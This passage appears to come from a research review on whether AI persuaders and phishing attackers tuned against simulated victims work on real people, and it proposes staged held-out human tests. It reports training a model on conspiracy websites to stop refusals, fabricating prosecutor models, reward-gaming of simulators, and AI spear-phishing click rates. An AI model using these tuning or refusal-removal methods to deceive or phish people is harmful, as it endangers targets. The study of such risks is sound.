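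Inaccuracy didn't seem to help persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it moved people 0.73 points less than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But Wei and colleagues' simulated juror moved further when the prosecutor made things up. The comparison is loose, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points, but it fits the suspicion that some of the juror's response was a quirk of the simulation.

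### Human data without a human gain

Training a model on human data doesn't guarantee that it will work on people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in stages and had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites to stop the model from refusing. The second taught it to imitate persuasive arguments. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed human readers' ratings more.

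The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first. The third stage, which most resembles tuning against a scorer, added 0.03, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

This is roughly the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' result, where selection helped and imitating 9,000 successful conversations did not (+0.26 points, p = 0.23). The methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Dalmiere and colleagues updated the model instead of choosing among its replies, and they picked the training settings using another model's judgments of coherence, not persuasiveness. The third stage may therefore have barely changed how the model argued.

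The study could also have missed a real gain of 0.2 standard deviations, because each group had about 167 people. GPT-4's texts moved people no more than a neutral text did. This is surprising given how well similar models do elsewhere, and it suggests that the set-up was not very sensitive.

### Images that fool machines and nudge people

Adversarial images in computer vision are a limited analogy. An adversarial image is a picture with small changes computed to make a neural network misclassify it. The network might confidently label a vase of flowers as a cat, while a person still sees a vase.

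*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments that looked for weaker effects on people. Participants saw two versions of the same picture, one altered to make a network classify it as a cat and the other as a truck, and had to say which looked more like a cat. Most felt that they were guessing, but participants reliably picked the "cat" version more often than the 50% expected if the changes had no effect on human vision. This held even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

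So an attack computed entirely against a model can have some effect on people, in the intended direction. But in the terms used for attacker models, the simulator gain was far larger than the human gain. The network changed its answer completely, while people showed a slight bias that appeared only because the experimenters forced them to choose. A phishing message with an equally faint effect would be useless to a scammer, though a large enough experiment could still find the effect statistically significant.

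### A simulated listener with explicit beliefs

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated listener that is more like a psychological theory than a prompted chatbot. It represents its beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked statements with a probability for each. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid might depend on whether short videos reduce attention spans.

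A language model first splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. It estimates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, $p$, from 0 to 1, and how much force it has on a particular belief, $f$. The force depends on the argument's relevance and on whether the listener is the kind of person who responds to logic, emotion or authority. An argument in favour of a belief then multiplies the odds of that belief by

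$$1 + f \cdot 2(p - 0.5)$$

For instance, with $f = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the multiplier is 1.4, so a belief at 50% rises to about 58%. The change spreads through the network to the claim under debate, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

The probabilities in the "model of human persuadability" came from a language model, not from people. A different language model generated the related beliefs for each of 27 claims. Moore, Goodman and colleagues used human data to evaluate the simulator.

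GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and an ordinary prompted listener 64.7. In a separate test, the researchers started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs about social media and compared the result with what people with similar starting beliefs had done. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1429 for the Bayesian listener, 0.1454 for the prompted one, and 0.1507 when predicting from another person's result.

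The Bayesian listener looks much more human than the prompted one, but it predicts people hardly any better on this test. Moore, Goodman and colleagues call the result a pilot signal because it covers only one claim and 84 conversations. About half of the participants barely changed their minds, so a simulator whose views never changed might also have scored fairly well.

The prompted listener was easier to exploit than the Bayesian one for a trivial persuader that just repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or false. This repetition moved the prompted listener further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, its belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet went from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 hardly moved it. When six persuaders competed, the trivial one came second with the prompted listener and last with the Bayesian one.

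The trivial persuader wasn't tested on people, but it's hard to believe that it would beat several of the most capable language models at persuading people. An attacker model tuned on the prompted listener could score well by learning to repeat itself.

A persuader might also be able to exploit the Bayesian listener by rewording one good point many times, because the listener's update formula does not discount arguments it has heard before. Moore, Goodman and colleagues did not train a persuader against this listener, and they leave to future work whether persuaders that do well with such a simulator also do well with people.

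### Four conditions for transfer

These cases suggest four conditions that might make gains carry over: data from people doing the same task, a narrow range of possible moves, limited optimisation pressure, and an outcome measured in behaviour. The table leaves out the Bayesian listener because its developers didn't tune anything on it.

| Case | Human data from the same task | What the method could vary | Optimisation | Outcome | Effect on people |
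|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Yes | A few options per trial | Heavy | Choices | Intended direction in all three tasks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Any text | Best of 12 or more per reply | Stated opinion | Clear with Llama, small with commercial models |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Similar task, other data set | Any text | Three passes over the data | Stated opinion | None detectable in the last stage |
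| Elsayed and Mozer | No, only labelled pictures | Pixels, within tight limits | Until the network is fooled | Forced choice | Slight |

The evidence is strongest for the need for human data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the task and the training method fixed in their comparison with Q-learning. In Suh and colleagues' study, only the simulator fitted to human data produced an assistant that people noticeably preferred. But the last stage of Dalmiere and colleagues' study shows that human data isn't sufficient.

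No experiment here varied only the range of moves. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuader could write anything, so a narrow range isn't strictly necessary. In practice, though, picking from a dozen ordinary replies is much narrower than training a model to write whatever scores highest.

Limited optimisation pressure doesn't seem necessary either, since Dezfouli and colleagues searched hard and their method still worked on people. Limiting it may matter more when the simulator has more quirks to exploit. The overoptimisation curves described earlier give a reason to expect this, but none of these four cases tested people at several levels of pressure.

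Hackenburg and colleagues obtained a gain with people, though they measured changes of opinion rather than behaviour. Their reward model also predicted changes of opinion, and this match may matter more than whether the outcome counts as behaviour. A phishing scorer fitted to people's ratings of how convincing a message looks could favour messages that earn higher ratings without getting more clicks.

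The comparison can't show which conditions matter most, because the four cases also differ in subject, method and size. It does suggest that attack models tuned on prompted simulated victims, such as Sato and colleagues', may work poorly on people, because these simulations use no data from people who faced the same attack and the attacker model can write almost anything.

An employer's phishing exercises are much closer to the favourable cases. The employer has records of which staff clicked on which messages. A program tuned on a model fitted to those records would have few ways to exploit the model's errors if it could only choose among a fixed set of messages and sending times. If any attack tuned on a model also works on people, this kind probably would.

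## How can a held-out human test detect overfitting?

The most direct way to detect overfitting is to test an attacker model on people at several stages of its tuning and see whether its success with them rises as much as its success on the simulator. Testing only the finished attacker is less informative, because a poor result could mean that the simulator exaggerates every improvement or that the later tuning only exploited the simulator's quirks.

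Nobody appears to have published such a test for an attacker or persuader tuned on simulated targets. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on people only after training, and Dezfouli and colleagues tested only the winning version of their adversary on people.

Dalmiere and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared successive training stages on 835 people. But they trained on arguments that people had rated, not on a simulated target, so they had no improvement against a simulator to compare with the improvement against people.

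Wei and colleagues recorded increases in both the simulated juror's belief and the number of fabrications as their persuaders trained, but they never tested the arguments on people. Presenting human jurors with arguments from the same saved versions of the persuaders would complete the test.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) used both people and simulated users to test algorithms that infer how a user likes to write. The two groups' results diverged, and the algorithms didn't help people enough to justify the extra computation. The paper warns that simulated users are likely to exaggerate results. The comparison didn't include several levels of tuning, so it can't show whether the exaggeration would grow with more tuning.

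### A staged test

A staged test of an attacker model could work like this:

1. Save the attacker before tuning, after light tuning and after heavy tuning, and change nothing afterwards.
2. Run each version on the simulated victim often enough that chance hardly affects its success rate.
3. Recruit people whose data nobody used in building the simulator or tuning the attacker, and randomly assign each person to one version.
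4. Count the same outcome on both sides, such as submitting a form.
5. At each stage, subtract the untuned attacker's success rate to get the simulator gain and the human gain.

The fourth step rules out comparing a simulated rating of 7 out of 10 with a human click. Other conditions should also match between the simulated and human tests. If the simulated victim reads one message with nothing else to do, while employees find it among forty others, the gains may differ for reasons unrelated to tuning.

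*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, shows how to build matching human and simulated arms. For each human participant, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user with that person's demographics and self-described values. In one condition, the simulated user received the same instructions as the person, talked to the same four models and ranked them. In the other, it only ranked the person's existing conversations.

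Using both conditions would help locate a simulated victim's errors. If it complies far more often in its own conversations than people do in theirs, but makes the same decisions as people when it reads their conversations up to the attacker's request, its errors probably come from how it behaves during the conversation, such as by volunteering too much, rather than from how it decides.

The attacker should also write many different messages. If 680 people all receive the same email from the heavily tuned version, the experiment tests only that email, not the attacker's general ability. Writing a new message for each person avoids this.

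Suppose the simulated victim complies with 10% of the untuned attacker's requests, 20% after light tuning and 30% after heavy tuning. The table shows invented results for people. The last column is the human gain divided by the simulator gain, first for light tuning and then for heavy.

| Pattern | People, untuned | People, light tuning | People, heavy tuning | Human gain ÷ simulator gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
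| Full transfer | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Steady exaggeration | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Overfitting, gains slow down | 10% | 15% | 16% | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Overfitting, gains reverse | 10% | 15% | 9% | 0.5, −0.1 |
| No transfer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0, 0 |

If the simulator consistently overstates the danger by a factor of two, more tuning still makes the attacker more dangerous to people. If the ratio of human to simulated results falls, the later tuning has mostly improved the simulator score. The no-transfer row is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have learned the simulator's quirks or lacked practice with realistic victims.

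These ratios become unreliable when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the rates have little room to move. An attacker that fools 90% of simulated victims before tuning can gain at most 10 percentage points.

### How many people does it take?

Take the simulator's prediction that heavy tuning raises compliance from 10% to 30%, and suppose that 200 people face each version. With the untuned attacker 20 of them comply (10%), and with the heavily tuned one 24 do (12%). The standard error of the difference is

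$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

so the 95% interval is 2 points plus or minus about 6, or −4 to +8. This rules out the predicted 20 points very comfortably. It doesn't rule out zero, so the study can't say whether the tuning helped at all.

Showing that a simulator exaggerates this badly is therefore cheap. Even with 50 people per arm, 5 and 6 of whom comply, the interval would be roughly −10 to +14, which still excludes 20. Measuring a small human gain is much more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

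$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. For a rise from 10% to 15%, that is about 680. For a rise from 10% to 12%, it is about 3,800.

Detecting overfitting also requires comparing the two increases in the human score. In the invented example, the simulator's score rises by 10 points at each step. If the simulator is accurate or exaggerates consistently, the human score should also rise equally at both steps. The researcher can subtract the first human increase from the second and test whether the result is below zero.

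| What the researcher wants to detect | True rates in people | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tuning helps | 10%, then 15% | 680 |
| Heavy tuning helps slightly | 10%, then 12% | 3,800 |
| Gains reverse | 10%, 15%, 9% | 440 |
| Gains slow down | 10%, 15%, 16% | 3,600 |

A study with about 1,300 people across three arms would detect an outright reversal, but detecting a slowdown would take almost 11,000. A slowdown seems more likely after moderate tuning. A researcher with a limited budget could put the stages further apart, so that the simulator predicts larger changes between them, or use a more informative outcome than yes or no.

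A cross-simulator test costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to screen attackers with one before running the more expensive human test. Liu and colleagues' persuader passed a cross-simulator test, so it would be a reasonable candidate for the human test.

### Removing a suspected quirk

A falling ratio suggests that the attacker has learned the simulator's quirks, but it doesn't show which ones. To test one suspected feature of the heavily tuned attacker's messages, the researcher can add an arm to the experiment, removing that feature and running the edited messages on the simulator and on a new group of people.

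If a feature of the attack works only on the simulator, removing it should lower the simulator's compliance sharply and leave people's roughly unchanged. In Sato and colleagues' evolved phishing messages, the obvious feature to remove is praise for things the target never did. In Wei and colleagues' trials, it might be telling the juror to update its belief. Suppose the simulator's compliance falls from 30% to 14% while people's stays at 12%. Most of the simulator gain then came from a feature that had no effect on people. If both fall by a similar amount, the feature persuaded people too.

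A claim that compliance was "roughly unchanged" needs a confidence interval. With 680 people in each of the two arms and compliance near 12%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 3.5 points either way, so the study could rule out a large effect on people but not a small one.

Cutting a suspect sentence from a message may also make it read abruptly, and people might react to that. As a precaution, the researcher can cut an equally long but unsuspected sentence from another set of messages. The researcher can also add the suspect feature to untuned messages. If this raises the simulator's compliance but not people's, that is good evidence of a quirk in the simulator, because the rest of the message never went through tuning.

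If removing the feature changes neither rate, either the suspicion was wrong or the attacker has several interchangeable tricks and needs only one. Removing the tricks together would help distinguish these cases.

### What "held out" demands

The test participants' responses must not influence the simulator, the tuning, or the choice of which attacker to report, so keeping their names out of the training data is not enough. The researcher should also define the stages, the outcome and the rules for excluding participants before seeing any results. Otherwise, the researcher could too easily choose a definition of "compliance" afterwards that makes the tuning appear to have worked.

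The last kind of influence, choosing an attacker by its test results, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a team has 20 tuned attackers that all have a true success rate of 10%, and tries each one on 200 people. The observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the best of the 20 will average about 14%. If the team reports that figure, it will overstate the attacker's success rate by about 4 points. On a new group of people, the same attacker would be expected to succeed about 10% of the time.

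This is best-of-n selection again, with the panel of people in place of the simulator. If the team then repeatedly tunes the winner and tests the new versions on the same people, the attacker will also learn to exploit whatever is peculiar to them. If, say, a third of them work in one department and click on anything about its new building, the attacker would get better at deceiving the panel but not anyone else.

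Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a phishing system for their 101-person trial, described in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The system records who clicks and can revise its prompts and templates accordingly. This is a sensible feature for studying what attackers might do, but people whose clicks have guided a revision are no longer held out, so the revised version has to be tested on new people.

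People may become more careful if researchers test successive versions of an attacker on the same panel. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a company's employees received more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails over twelve months. No one got the same template twice or received more than ten emails. These limits make the exercises less predictable, but employees who failed also received immediate feedback designed to make them more careful. If a researcher tested the untuned attacker in January and the heavily tuned one in December, the year of training could hide a real gain. All versions of the attacker should be tested at the same time, on separate groups of people.

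The simplest safeguard is to split the participants into two groups at the start. The team can use the first group as often as it likes to choose among attackers, and uses the second only once, for the final comparison.

### Can simulated responses replace some of the people?

If 680 people per arm is too many, researchers might try to recruit 200 and make up the difference with simulated responses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is legitimate in behavioural research generally.

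They criticise the common practice of checking that a language model matches people in one setting and then trusting it in a related one. Even a fairly accurate model can badly distort a comparison if its errors differ between the groups. In one demonstration they cite, labels that were right 90% of the time produced an estimate that was off by about 30%, and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The problem is especially serious when testing the effect of tuning, because tuning favours messages that the simulator overrates, so the simulator's errors are very likely to differ between the tuned and untuned arms.

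Statistical calibration is the more careful alternative. The researcher collects human and simulated responses to the same small set of cases, measures how far the simulator is off, and uses that to correct a larger set of simulated responses. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y - \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{same}} - \bar f_{\text{extra}})$$

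Here $\bar Y$ is people's average response to the small set of cases, $\bar f_{\text{same}}$ is the simulator's average response to those same cases, and $\bar f_{\text{extra}}$ is its average over a larger set tested only on the simulator. The bracketed term uses the simulator's responses to adjust for the possibility that the small set was unusually easy or hard, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that adjustment. If the simulator's responses don't help predict people's, a well-chosen $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human average.

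The method requires that the two sets of cases come from the same distribution and that the simulator wasn't trained on either set, but the simulator doesn't have to be accurate.

Tuned messages break the first condition. Return to the example in which the simulator and people both comply with 10% of untuned requests, while heavy tuning raises the simulator to 30% and people to 12%. A researcher who has human responses only to untuned messages will find no error to correct. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula estimates people's compliance with tuned messages as

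$$10\% - (10\% - 30\%) = 30\%$$

when the true figure is 12%. With $\lambda = 0$, it gives 10%, which is just the rate for untuned messages. Some value in between happens to give 12%, but the untuned data can't show which. Collecting more human responses to untuned messages doesn't help either. It only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

Hullman and colleagues mention weighting as a way to handle different distributions. The researcher could give more weight to untuned messages that resemble tuned ones. But if only 1% of untuned messages contain the feature the attacker learned to use, about seven of 680 people will have seen it, and the correction would depend on those seven. If the feature never occurs in untuned messages, weighting cannot recover its effect.

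Other researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation, which means predicting the results of one way of acting from records of another. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) studies it in a game where an expert chooses which review to show a person, who then decides what to do. Predicting how people will respond to an expert with an unfamiliar strategy is hard there, even though every expert picks from existing reviews. It is probably harder with a tuned attacker, which can write sentences that nobody in the data has read.

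Calibration works if people respond to messages from every stage, including the heavily tuned one, but it reduces the required human sample only modestly. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. A similar gain would reduce the number of people needed per arm from 680 to about 600.

The saving is small and depends on how well the simulator predicts individual responses. If the correlation between simulated and human responses is $\rho$, even unlimited simulation multiplies the effective sample size by only $1/(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 adds a third. GPT-5.5's agreement with posters on ChangeMyView corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, which would add about 4%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the bias reliably would be just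 as happy using the human data alone. In a staged test of attackers, the researcher probably would.

### What two phishing trials achieved

Researchers have already sent AI-written phishing emails to people at the scale a staged test would need. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues report the larger of two recent trials in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
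|---|---|---|
| People | 101 volunteers recruited around universities | 7,741 employees of one university |
| What they were told | To expect targeted marketing emails | To expect a phishing exercise |
| Clicks, generic email | 12% | 4.1% (written by people), 3.7% (AI) |
| Clicks, personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Clicks, personalised by AI | 54%, or 56% with human edits | 10.4% |
| Cost per personalised AI email | About 5 cents | About 3 cents |

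The percentages for the larger trial are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because they divide the 330 clicks by all 3,310 emails sent, including 133 that never arrived.

More than half of the volunteers in one study clicked on AI-personalised emails, compared with a tenth of the employees in another. The models and emails differed, and so did what the people had been told. The volunteers had supplied their field of work and were expecting messages based on it, while the employees had just been told to delete anything suspicious. A simulator could match one of these click rates and be far from the other, which is a strong reason to compare gains within one study rather than a simulated rate with a published human one.

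Random assignment matters even in a study this large. Czybik and colleagues could personalise emails only for employees with information online, and those without any got a generic email. Their headline result, that personalisation almost triples the click rate, therefore comes partly from comparing different kinds of people. They also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have information online, and about 6% clicked. Among comparable recipients, then, personalisation slightly less than doubled the click rate, which is still a clear effect but considerably smaller than the headline figure.

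Heiding and colleagues did randomise everyone, but the links in 11 of their 24 emails by human experts accidentally appeared in expanded form. The click rate for those emails was 72%, which leaves 5 clicks among the other 13, or 38%. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance. But if formatting can affect clicks this much, the arms of a staged test must differ only in the attacker's tuning, and even the links must look the same.

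Their groups are also so small that the 95% interval for the difference between the AI emails and the experts' extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. A staged test of this size could detect a simulator that grossly exaggerates an attack's success, but little else. The 7,741 employees would be enough for two arms of 3,800, which could detect a true rise from 10% to 12%.

Labour costs more than generating the emails and paying participants. Czybik and colleagues estimate that generating 4,010 personalised emails costs about $120. Heiding and colleagues paid each volunteer $5, and at that rate, paying four arms of 680 people each would cost $13,600. They estimate that developing their tool took about 260 hours, or roughly $16,000 at an engineer's wage. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, a senior researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails by hand.

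### Consent, harmless outcomes and debriefing

Neither trial obtained full informed consent. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers agreed to receive emails but did not know that the emails imitated phishing or that the researchers tracked clicks. The university's review board approved the deception. All links led to a survey about the study, and the volunteers later received a full explanation and advice on protecting themselves.

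Czybik and colleagues ran their trial within the university's mandatory phishing training, so employees could not opt out. Their institutions had no American-style review board. Data protection officers and the university administration approved the study, and the elected staff council approved the mandatory training. Employees received a general warning a week before the emails started and a debriefing a week after they ended. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice, and the researchers analysed clicks only in aggregate.

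They argue that these employees would have received phishing emails in training anyway, so the added risk was small. That argument is weaker for a heavily tuned attacker, because nobody can rule out beforehand that tuning has made it unusually good at deceiving people, which is what the test is meant to find out. An employer's right to run security training also doesn't obviously extend to testing an experimental manipulator on its staff.

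Czybik and colleagues read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content. A staged test of single messages could do the same, provided the reviewers don't know which version wrote each message and apply the same rules to all. If they rejected the heavily tuned attacker's most manipulative messages more often, they would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. Reviewing a live conversation is harder because the attacker writes each reply during the exchange and might ask for something private or frighten someone. A researcher would need automatic filters, a person able to step in, and a form that discards whatever the participant types.

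A less risky first test could use a task that people can fully consent to. Volunteers could play the juror in the old criminal trials used by Wei and colleagues, hear arguments from the prosecutor model at one stage of its training, and state how likely the defendant is to be guilty. Nobody would lose money or reveal a password, and participants could learn afterwards which evidence was invented. One group could be told, as the simulated juror was, that the prosecutor's evidence is true, and another could be warned that it might not be.

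A change in belief would also be a more informative outcome than a click. If people's changes in belief had a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 people per arm would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between two stages. Wei and colleagues' training raised the simulated juror's shift by 0.37 for the smaller model, so the test could detect a gain in people even if it were much smaller.

### Are the participants a proxy too?

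One could object that the human test just replaces one simulator with another, because study participants are not real victims. They have usually given some form of consent, they know or suspect that researchers are involved, and nothing bad happens if they comply. The participants in these two trials also came from universities.

Participants in a held-out test may well behave unlike real victims, which can make the estimate too high or too low. But the attack model was not tuned on them, so tuning has not selected for their peculiarities. The simulator's errors are worse because tuning favors attacks that exploit them. A large gain on held-out people would be hard to explain unless the model had learned something about people.

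A held-out human test cannot detect overfitting to a quirk that the participants share with the simulator. Volunteer jurors told to believe the prosecutor, for example, might accept invented evidence for the same reason that the simulated juror does. Someone playing a role, like a language model, also has no savings to protect. The more closely a study has people act out the simulator's situation, the more of its quirks they could share. A field trial with unsuspecting employees reduces this problem but is harder to justify ethically.

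The gain from tuning can also depend on who is tested. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, the effects of training depended on the participants' initial attitudes, so a sample with different opinions could have produced a different result. Scammers look for people who are lonely, ill or confused, but researchers have good reasons not to recruit them. Tuning that fails to improve attacks on university staff who get regular phishing training might still improve attacks on recently widowed people.

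Clicks are also only a proxy for financial loss. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. At their middle value of 2.35%, a 54% click rate means that about 13 in 1,000 recipients lose money. Tuning could raise the click rate by attracting curious people who would never pay, and in a trial that measured only clicks, the attack would appear to have become more effective against people.
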